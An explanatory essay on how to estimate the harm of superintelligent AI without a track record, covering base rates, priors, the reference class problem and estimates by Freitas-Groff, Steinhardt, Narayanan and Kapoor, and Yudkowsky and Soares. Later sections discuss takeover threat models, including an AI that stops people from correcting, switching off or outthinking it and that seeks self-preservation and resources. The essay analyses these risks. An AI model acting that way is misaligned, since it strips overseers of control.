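# Estimating the harm of superintelligent AI without a track record

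## What a track record contributes to an estimate of harm

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Some writers set the bar lower. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, for example, uses the word for an AI that is generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task. No such system has existed, but researchers, companies and governments argue about how much harm one might do, and in particular about whether it might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If a small population survived but could never rebuild, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

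People also use "existential risk" differently, so two people who quote a probability of it may be estimating different events. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), for example, uses the term broadly enough to include the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly associated with it.

A track record is the set of observed outcomes of earlier cases. For most dangers, people who want to estimate future harm start with this record, which shows how often harm occurred and how large it was. Motor insurers, hospitals and airlines have long track records. Superintelligence has none, and much of the dispute about its dangers is about what, if anything, can replace one.

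### Probability and severity

An estimate of harm combines the probability of a harmful event with how severe the harm would be if it happened. Beard, Rowe and Fox multiply the two to get the risk from a given threat. Insurers do the same with past claims, and call the two parts frequency and severity. In an example from Werner and Modlin's textbook on insurance pricing, an insurer has covered 2,000,000 units of risk (in home insurance, a unit is one house for one year) and received 100,000 claims, which cost $300 million in total. Frequency is claims divided by units, or 5%. Severity is cost divided by claims, or $3,000. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of $150 per unit, which the insurer uses as the basis for its price.

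The same $150 could come from rarer, larger losses. Suppose that only 100 of the 2,000,000 houses made a claim, at $3 million each. The frequency would drop to 0.005%, but the expected loss per house would still be $150. A small insurer with 10,000 houses would see about 500 claims a year in the original case. In the altered case, it would see none in most years, even though its expected loss would be the same.

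Average severity summarizes a severity distribution, which gives the probabilities of harms of different sizes if a harmful event occurs. When the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but account for much of the expected harm, an average from a short record can be far too low. Considering only extinction avoids this problem, because severity is fixed and only the probability has to be estimated, but it leaves out every smaller harm.

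Even a long record needs correcting before use. An insurance price is an estimate of future costs, as Werner and Modlin stress, so actuaries adjust past claims for inflation, new laws and changes in the mix of customers. These adjustments take judgement even in home insurance, where what is insured changes slowly.

### Choosing the cases to count

Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Introduction to Loss Data Analytics* describes how insurers sort policyholders into classes with similar risk profiles, charge everyone in a class the same price, and revise that price at renewal based on the customer's own claims. Forecasters call such a group a reference class, meaning a set of past cases treated as similar enough to a new case to estimate how likely an outcome is. The base rate is how often that outcome occurred within the class. If 300 of the 10,000 drivers of a certain age in a certain city crashed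 last year, the base rate is 3%, which is the natural first estimate for another driver of that age in that city.

Most insurance estimates are interpolations, in which the new case falls within the range of past cases. An insurer with records on drivers aged 44 and 46 can price a policy for a 45-year-old even if it has no records on drivers of that age. Extrapolation means using a pattern in observed cases to infer what happens outside their range. It requires the further assumption that the pattern continues there, which the observed cases alone cannot establish.

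Theory can sometimes substitute for a track record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate the energy of an impact to its frequency, which lets them estimate how often a very large one occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an exception, possible only because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event.

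### When the event has never happened

A record can also consist entirely of cases in which nothing went wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A first report on the new one covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. It would be a mistake to conclude that the new agent carries no risk, because even if it were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

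A clean record can be used to calculate an upper bound on the risk. If each trial independently carries the same probability *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* trials without disaster is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound. If the true probability were any higher, a run this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the 167 patients, the bound is 1.8%, or twelve times the known risk of the old agent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule when reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and stated it for series of more than 30 patients.

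An upper bound can be a bad best guess. Winkler and his co-authors came to the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives in an experimental screening programme. Assuming a higher false-positive rate lowers the estimated chance that the child had the disorder, which was the figure that mattered to the family. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate looks cautious, but it puts that chance at only 1.8%, while the authors' best estimate of the rate puts it at 5.3%.

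A best guess requires a prior, which states how plausible the different values of *p* seemed before any trial took place. One convenient family of priors, written Beta(*a*, *b*), works as though the estimator had already seen *a* disasters in *a* + *b* imaginary trials. After *n* real trials without disaster, the probability of disaster on the next trial is

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It gives 1/(*n* + 2), a case of Laplace's rule of succession. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, and gives 0.5/(*n* + 1). Statisticians use both priors to represent having little or no information.

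| Trials without disaster | Upper bound, 3/*n* | Upper bound, exact | Next trial, uniform prior | Next trial, Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 3.75% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 43% | 35% | 11% | 6.3% |
| 0 | undefined | 100% | 50% | 50% |

After 80 clean trials, the two priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two, but everyone can agree that the next trial will probably pass without disaster. After seven, the bound excludes little, and 3/*n* is a poor approximation to it. With no trials, the bound excludes nothing, and the formula for the next trial reduces to *a*/(*a* + *b*), which depends only on the two prior parameters the estimator chose beforehand.

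Both priors give 50% on the bottom row because each is symmetrical between disaster and no disaster, so their agreement is no reason to trust the figure. For the contrast agent, Winkler and his co-authors chose a different prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), based on the old agent's record. It gives 0.15% before any patient has received the new agent, 0.12% after seven clean cases and 0.04% after 80. At *n* = 0 its estimate is more than 300 times lower than the uniform prior's, and no data exist to choose between them. Even after 80 clean cases, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 30. In most sciences the exact prior matters little because evidence keeps correcting it. But evidence about existential risk is sparse, as Beard and colleagues observe, so the prior has a disproportionate influence on the estimate.

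In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson shows that a supposedly neutral prior can give implausible probabilities at the start of a record. Davidson estimates when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and counts each year of research since 1956 as a trial. A uniform prior implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten, which nobody who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would accept. Davidson instead favours a starting probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, based on looser comparisons with other technologies, and finds that this choice affects the result more than any other input. The same arithmetic applies to estimates of harm, although Davidson forecasts only when AGI will arrive.

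The count *n* also depends on how we choose to divide the observed time into trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If the same decade is ten yearly trials, the chance is 10 in 21, or 48%. To avoid this dependence, they treat time as continuous. After *T* years without the event, the probability of at least one in the next *t* years is then *t*/(*T* + *t*), which is 50% for the earthquake. They warn that the formula does poorly when the period of observation is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. At *T* = 0 it breaks down, because it makes the event certain within any period, however brief.

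### One case, many reference classes

Everything so far depends on someone having settled which cases to count. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn showed why that is hard. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so the two frequencies, though both correct, support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. This is the reference class problem: any single case belongs to many classes, and the outcome can have a different frequency in each.

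The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but each added detail makes the class more like the case at hand and leaves fewer members to count. A class narrowed until it contains only the case itself has no base rate. The advice also doesn't resolve the case of Venn's traveller unless someone has kept statistics on Englishmen with consumption in Madeira.

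Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the problem. Versions of all the leading interpretations of probability run into it, and the versions that avoid it don't explain why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to a condition. The man then has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and no unconditional fact determines which is the real one. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which condition to rely on in practice.

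Insurers can still estimate risk despite this problem, for two reasons. First, the candidate classes usually lead to similar estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in the essay AI as Normal Technology that estimates of car-accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data insurers use, a difference they can absorb. Second, insurers make many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that this makes the problem easier, since statistical tools can minimise it across the whole set of predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. The first superintelligent system would be an individual case, and the candidate classes for it do not lead to similar estimates.

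### Risk, uncertainty and unknown outcomes

An outcome can be uncertain for several reasons. The roll of a fair die is uncertain because of chance, though everyone knows that the probability of a six is one in six. A loaded die also has a definite probability of landing on six, which its maker may know but a player may not. The player can estimate it by rolling the die a few hundred times. Track records are good for reducing this kind of ignorance.

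In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. According to a commentary published by FEE, an American economics foundation, Knight recognised two ways to measure uncertainty. People can calculate it, as with dice, or use statistics from past experience, as with warehouse fires. An entrepreneur weighing a new venture can do neither. The entrepreneur will still form an estimate, but in Knight's view has no valid basis for grouping the venture with others. On this account, Knightian uncertainty is the most severe form of the reference class problem.

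Sometimes an estimator cannot list the possible outcomes, as with a die whose faces nobody has seen. Because the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, the estimator has to add a category for "something else" and guess its probability. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or even the list of possible outcomes.

Many Bayesians do not accept Knight's distinction as a limit on probability. For them a probability is a degree of belief, and a person can have one about anything, provided, as Beard, Rowe and Fox say, that the person gives reasons others can challenge. A Bayesian can therefore put a number on harm from superintelligence as readily as on a loaded die. Knight's distinction then matters for how far others should rely on that number. The zero-trial arithmetic suggests caution, because two careful people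 with different priors can reach estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds, with no observation to bring them closer.

### What is missing for superintelligence

Superintelligence has had zero trials, so it belongs on the bottom row of the table. No one has settled what would count as a trial, either. It could be one system, one year of a system's operation, or one decision to release a system, and the earthquake example shows that the choice affects the estimate.

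Nobody has seen a superintelligent system do harm of any size, so there are also no observed severities from which to estimate an average, let alone a distribution. For human extinction, nobody can ever collect such a sample. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, remarked that apocalyptic predictions are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If people had died out earlier, nobody would be here to look back, so anyone who does will find a history without human extinction, however likely extinction was. Researchers who study existential risk call this effect the anthropic shadow.

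An estimate of the harm of superintelligent AI can draw only on the records of earlier technologies, animal extinctions, deadly accidents and the AI systems already in use. Whether these records help depends on how similar the cases are to superintelligence, and people disagree about that. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor consider three proposed comparisons (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths) and conclude that none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that the uniqueness of superintelligent AI is a matter of degree.

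Researchers take four positions on how to estimate this harm without a track record. Some start from the closest past cases. Freitas-Groff (2023) does this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, while granting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Others think the past is a poor guide because a superintelligent system would differ from everything before it in the respects that limited earlier harms. A third group, including Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks no current probability estimate should guide public policy, even if people use such estimates privately. A fourth group would build the estimate from scenarios and models, breaking the event into steps and judging the probability of each step given the ones before it.

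## The case for estimating from the closest past examples

People who start from past cases think an imperfect base rate is a safer starting point than an argument with no data behind it, even though they don't think superintelligence closely resembles any of those cases. They think anyone who knows of a relevant difference can adjust the figure afterwards. Their confidence in this method comes largely from the psychology of planning, where researchers can compare forecasts with results.

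### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year he asked each member how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own guess was in the same range, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% of them had never finished, that the others had taken seven to ten years, and that Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later, and nobody used the book.

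Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's first forecast an inside view, because it started from the project's details. An outside view starts from the base rate in similar cases, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the current one. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat every problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. They wrote that if people apply both methods with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

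Kahneman concedes that the accuracy of the outside view in his story was a fluke. But he argues that big projects can go wrong in many ways. Most of these are too unlikely for anyone to plan for, but together they make some serious trouble probable. The other textbook teams hadn't foreseen their troubles either, so their completion times already include the effect of surprises.

Experiments also support estimating from past examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises how people apply the outside view to AI, but his *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which thinking through the details made forecasts worse. Psychologists asked one group to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both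 groups finished three days before, on average.

In *Superforecasting*, Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who ran large forecasting tournaments, report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. Freitas-Groff cites this finding as a reason to do the same for AI, and adds that history can test many of the arguments that AI is dangerous. These arguments are claims about intelligence in general, for example that almost any intelligent agent will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. If so, earlier intelligent beings should have behaved that way too.

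### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff's exercise, which its author describes as rough and non-academic, estimates both the probability that superhuman AGI causes human extinction and the share of the resources now available to people that the AGI would come to control. Freitas-Groff expects the probability of existential catastrophe to fall between the two results, because an AI that controlled a great deal might still leave people better off. The estimates below cover the first fifty years of such a system.

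The most heavily weighted class is species that appeared with far greater abilities than their neighbours. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, as did 67% of megafauna genera, the next grouping up. But humans may not be typical of the class. There are eight species of great ape, all intelligent by animal standards, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never driven any species extinct. Averaging the 50% figure for humans over all eight gives 6.25% per great ape species, and averaging it over all 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The class also includes invasive mammals. Each new mammal predator on an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while each new herbivore had no effect.

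Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so Freitas-Groff has to convert the human figures into fifty-year ones, using two assumptions about AI's speed. If AI acts at the speed of a biological species, it will cause roughly no extinctions in fifty years. If its speed depends on how much computation it performs, fifty years is enough for it to do as much damage as humans have done. Freitas-Groff gives each assumption half the weight. The weighted arithmetic mean for the class is 6.69%.

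For the class of threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that might plausibly have seemed, at the time, to threaten extinction. None caused it, so Freitas-Groff uses the Beta(0.5, 0.5) estimate for a clean record. Counting inventions one at a time gives 0.6%, which implies about 81 of them. Grouping them into distinct categories gives 5%, or nine categories. A third count takes the share of today's emerging technologies that look threatening and applies it to the past, which gives 6.3%, or about seven inventions. The estimates differ by a factor of ten even though all three counts describe the same history. Their weighted mean is 3.94%. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the estimate from this class as something like an upper bound, since it ignores other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

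Estimates for known extinction threats are much lower. This class covers dangers whose risk someone has estimated with some empirical basis, including large asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks. Bioterrorism has the highest figure, 0.056% over fifty years, and the mean is 0.00539%. Freitas-Groff expects this benchmark to be too low for AI, because killing every human is very hard to do by accident and easier for something that pursues a goal.

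Freitas-Groff gives little weight to two more classes. The first is harm that AI systems have already caused, which Freitas-Groff calls uninformative for extrapolation because the data are so sparse. The second is product defects, where the entries range from the chance of dying from recalled meat to 58.5%, the share of US car models that manufacturers recalled within fifty years. Freitas-Groff's results for extinction follow.

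| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest and highest entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newly dominant species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 0.61% to 6.33% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% | 0.00000002% to 58.5% |
| AI systems to date | 0.0718% | 0.139% | 0 to 0.104% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | 0 to 0.056% |

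(The highest entry for AI systems looks like a slip. It is the same as the ten-year figure, and it is lower than the geometric mean, which is impossible.)

Freitas-Groff concludes that the starting probability of extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The range for AI control of resources is 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. This estimate draws on cases such as humans, who now use about half of the world's land, and governments, whose spending equals 44% of GDP in the United States. Freitas-Groff was surprised that control came out so much more likely than extinction. The difference arises partly because history contains many examples of one group taking over most of the available resources, and none of human extinction.

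### What drives the answer

Switching the reference class from known extinction threats to newly dominant species multiplies the estimate by more than a thousand. The averaging method matters almost as much. If one class gives a risk of 10% and another gives 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the lower figure were a million times smaller. The geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff calculates from the odds, is about 0.1%, halfway between the two figures in powers of ten. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest entry. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75%, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of 0.03% calculated from the same data.

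Which average to use depends on what the entries represent. If one of the classes is the right guide to AI and we don't know which, the rules of probability imply an arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each class is to be the right one. Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds to pool several people's opinions about a single event, because it keeps one very high guess from dominating the result. Freitas-Groff reports both. The classes seem closer to the first case, which is a reason to prefer the higher figures, those from the arithmetic mean. But that also makes the weights more important, and Freitas-Groff set them by intuition.

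The entries also contain less independent evidence than it appears from their number, because most of those in the species class come from the spread of *Homo sapiens*, divided by different numbers. Someone who thinks AI will be to humans what humans were to the mammoth will divide by one and get 50%, while someone who thinks of AI as one more clever primate will divide by 450.

Even the undivided figure needs care, because humans did not cause all of the extinctions that followed their arrival. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, relies mainly on a survey by the palaeontologists Koch and Barnosky, who attribute the losses in Australia and on most islands almost entirely to humans, most of those in Eurasia to climate change, and those in North America mainly to humans, made worse by climate. Freitas-Groff notes that megafauna losses were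 62% to 80% in Australia and the Americas, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside them. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI will advance too suddenly for people to adapt. Part of the gap may come from climate, but if the parallel holds, the right figure for AI depends on how fast it arrives, and a single average for the whole class hides that difference.

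### Counting past catastrophes

Harms smaller than extinction have occurred often enough to count. To estimate their frequency, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events, all of them wars, famines or epidemics, have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed 10% of humanity, the rate is about 0.2% a year, which implies a 5% chance of at least one in the next 25 years.

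In these figures, among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, an event ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. The severity distribution therefore has a heavy tail, with the rarer, larger events accounting for about as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. Steinhardt doesn't extend the pattern as far as extinction. Doing so would give an extinction risk of about 0.02% a year, or 1% over fifty years, which is nearly two hundred times Freitas-Groff's mean for known extinction threats. There is little reason to trust an extrapolation that long, since an event that kills a tenth of humanity may have no way of reaching the survivors.

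Steinhardt points out two weaknesses in the count. First, catastrophes appear to become more frequent around 1500 and again around 1900, most likely because earlier records are missing. Even famines follow this pattern, though better farming should have made them rarer. Second, calendar years may be the wrong unit. World economic output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if danger grows with economic change, there should be many more catastrophes per decade now than in the Middle Ages. Steinhardt sees no sign of that in the data but hasn't tested it in detail.

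The historical count gives a 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, and Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points. No new technology has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, which Steinhardt counts as evidence against expecting one from AI. But AI shares features with the things that have caused them. It can copy itself like a pathogen and coordinate like an army. The outside view is meant to start from an anchor and adjust it, but here the adjustment is twice the size of the anchor, so two-thirds of the 15% total comes from a judgement about AI rather than from the historical count.

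### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on AI catastrophe, but they also reason from past cases, using earlier technologies rather than counts of disasters. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, places AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to include technologies that transform society. They claim that such technologies spread over decades, that people and institutions adapt during that time, and that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

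Most of the evidence concerns how quickly new technologies take effect. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines. AI has also spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor list about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and find that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, and the argument depends on whether the gap between trying AI and relying on it stays wide.

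Slow spread can limit harm because it gives people time to notice failures and respond. After the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the harms of AI to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality.

Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario has two gaps as an estimate of harm from superintelligence. First, they present it as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The median is a poor guide to expected harm when unlikely outcomes could be extremely harmful. If AI had a 10% chance of killing most of humanity and otherwise behaved like electricity, the median outcome would still look like electricity. Second, they limit the scenario to AI short of superintelligence, a concept they regard as incoherent in its usual form. The record of electricity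 therefore supports their forecast only if AI remains the same kind of technology.

Critics challenge that condition. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes, among other things, the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving normally, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that those about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Such a failure would weaken the case for using electricity as the guide, though it would not show that AI is catastrophic.

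### Arguments for an exception

*But AI is Different* (2026), an essay that a blogger posted for an unnamed friend, defends the use of precedent by criticizing the usual way of dismissing it. One of its examples is that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, which might suggest that they could control AI systems. The standard reply is that slaves had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. The author objects that a reply like this is always available, because nobody has specified the future system and people can describe it as different in whatever way their argument requires. The author calls one version of this move "reference-class escape" and thinks it explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk as low as 1% or as high as 50%.

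The essay then argues that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who argued fiercely about matters like "the working class" versus "the people" and overlooked factors that later proved more important for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange. It adds that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

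This is good advice about humility, but the essay doesn't collect past claims that something was a real exception and count how many turned out to be right, as its own method requires. Some would have been right, such as a claim in 1700 that economic growth was about to leave its historical range. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, estimates that the farming economy doubled about every 860 years, and that doubling times fell to 58 years after 1730 and later to about 15.

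In a comment below the essay, a self-described AI agent called Luci replied that the point about underspecified systems applies to both sides of the argument, since forcing an unprecedented system into a reference class is as arbitrary as exempting it from one. Another commenter accepted past technologies as a guide to how fast AI will spread, but not to whether it will automate all human mental work, because there is a clear mechanism by which AI could do that and television never had one.

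### Reference class tennis

When a case belongs to many reference classes, each side can pick the one that suits it. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and illustrates it with three classes for self-improving AI. The commenter taw compared belief in such a system to earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had never come true. Hanson grouped self-improving AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky preferred a class containing the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do what only evolution had done before. The first class implies that nothing will happen, the second that the whole economy will accelerate, and the third that the past will be a useless guide.

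In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said that people in such cases make a "selective search for a reference class that supports a foregone conclusion". If so, the base rate only restates their inside view. He also argues that the experiments on planning don't carry over to AI, because they studied repeated tasks such as homework and Christmas shopping, whereas superintelligence would arrive only once. Hanson answered that people can debate the merits of a class by asking how ambiguous its defining concept is and how well that concept has served earlier forecasters. By that standard, "technologies that people feared" is a poor class, because everyone will draw up a different list. "Asteroids wider than ten kilometres" is a better one, but it has little to do with AI, and classes that are easier to define and count generally tend to resemble superintelligence less.

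*Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends combining several reference classes and models instead of choosing one, partly in response to another of Yudkowsky's complaints, that forecasters who rely on one class claim to know too much. Freitas-Groff responds similarly to the charge of "reference class tennis". Some classes are still more plausible than others, and a collection of them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a given answer. In this collection, the fate of the megafauna is the only precedent that by itself puts the probability of extinction well above one-half, so anyone who starts that high has to defend that comparison. Starting from one in a million requires explaining why AI, which might pursue goals of its own, is no more dangerous than asteroids and exploding stars.

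The spread limits reasonable opinion, but only loosely. The top of Freitas-Groff's range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, and one person chose both the classes and their weights. Another careful person could choose differently and move either end. Even the bottom of the range is not negligible, because a 1 in 10,000 probability that AI kills eight billion people means an expected loss of 800,000 lives.

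The range also lets people see how strong their other arguments must be to support their final estimate. Freitas-Groff recommends using it as a starting point and asking what odds ratio each further argument implies. A probability of 4% is odds of 1 to 24, so someone who moves from 4% to 50% needs further evidence that is 24 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as it is if AI won't. Someone who starts from the geometric mean of 0.03% needs evidence more than 3,000 times as likely to reach 50%.

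## The case that past systems say little about superintelligent ones

Freitas-Groff's reference classes and Steinhardt's counts are a guide to superintelligence only if whatever limited harm in the past would limit it again. Many of the people most worried about superintelligence think it would not. They accept that AI has done little damage so far compared with wars or epidemics, and they put this down to the weakness of the systems. Their argument has three premises:

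1. A record supports a forecast only if the process that produced the record continues.
2. AI has done limited harm so far partly because people could correct the systems, switch them off or outthink them.
3. A superintelligent system could stop people from doing any of these things.

If all three are true, the process that produced the record would end with the first superintelligent system, and the mild harm from past systems would be no reason to expect mild harm from that one.

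The first premise applies to all extrapolation, and few people dispute it. The third follows fairly directly from the definition of superintelligence, although a system that is better than people at cognitive work would still need some way to control its own power supply. The second is harder to assess. AI systems may have done little harm because people caught their mistakes, because nobody put them in charge of much, or because they had no tendency to cause large harms. Superintelligence would end people's ability to catch mistakes, but it would not by itself create a tendency to harm. The argument is therefore strongest if human correction is the main reason AI systems have done little harm, and nobody has measured how much it contributed.

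### Russell's chicken

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example of this kind of failure in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day and then one day wrings its neck. On its last morning, the chicken had more evidence than ever that it would be fed. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a bad morning after 100 good ones would have been 1 in 102. The man fed the chicken because he wanted to eat it, so his reason for feeding it was also his reason for killing it. Counting more mornings would not have revealed this danger without knowing why people raise chickens.

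The comparison with AI is loose in several ways. The farmer planned the killing from the start, while the argument about AI requires only that a limit on harm disappears. Anyone watching the neighbour's flock could also have counted how many chickens reached old age, whereas there are no other superintelligent systems to observe. And Russell's story focuses on the one morning when the chicken's forecast fails, but a chicken that expected to die every morning would have been wrong on all the earlier ones. The story shows that a long, clean record can mislead, but not how often this happens.

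### Drawing from the same barrel

Yudkowsky explains when a record can be trusted in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He gives the example of predicting when students will finish an assignment from when they finished their last few. The new assignment resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other, and roughly the same causes determine when students finish each one. A forecaster in that position can reasonably stop collecting arguments and use the base rate.

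Yudkowsky argues that some people who compare self-improving AI to past events, such as the invention of farming, use the phrase "outside view" to shut down further argument. Yudkowsky proposes dropping the labels, listing the events themselves and asking how much they imply about the new case. The growth rate of farming populations, for example, then seems to imply very little about a program that can improve its own design.

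Hanson, whom the essay criticises by name, objected in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end the discussion, but maintained that one of his posts had. Another commenter pointed out that people can expect a certain kind of evidence to be weak and still be willing to hear it. Yudkowsky's complaint about ending discussion applies to people who treat the base rate as final, so it does not apply to Freitas-Groff, who invites readers to adjust the starting estimate.

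Yudkowsky recommends reasoning about causes, rather than using base rates, to make "weak, vague" predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. A vague prediction is more likely to come true than a student's prediction of an exact finishing date. But it gives neither a probability nor an amount of harm, so it cannot replace the estimate it is meant to discredit.

### Methods that must work the first time

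Yudkowsky developed the argument further with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* credits them with "new heights of unambivalence". According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's thesis is that AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth.

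In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on experience because it comes from AIs too weak to overpower people. When such an AI fails, people can study the failure and retrain it, but once an AI is strong enough to overpower them, a serious failure is final. Engineers therefore have to develop their safety methods on weaker systems and then rely on those methods for a stronger one without having seen them work there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair. Probes that passed their ground tests have still failed in space. Engineers can build another probe after such a loss, but they might not get a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence.

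Transformer's *Book Review* quotes an analogy from the end of the book it reviews, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung but the top one brings a company five times as much money as the last. The top rung kills everyone, and no one knows which rung it is. Each successful step is good evidence that the next one will pay, so the companies could have a perfect record until they reach the top rung.

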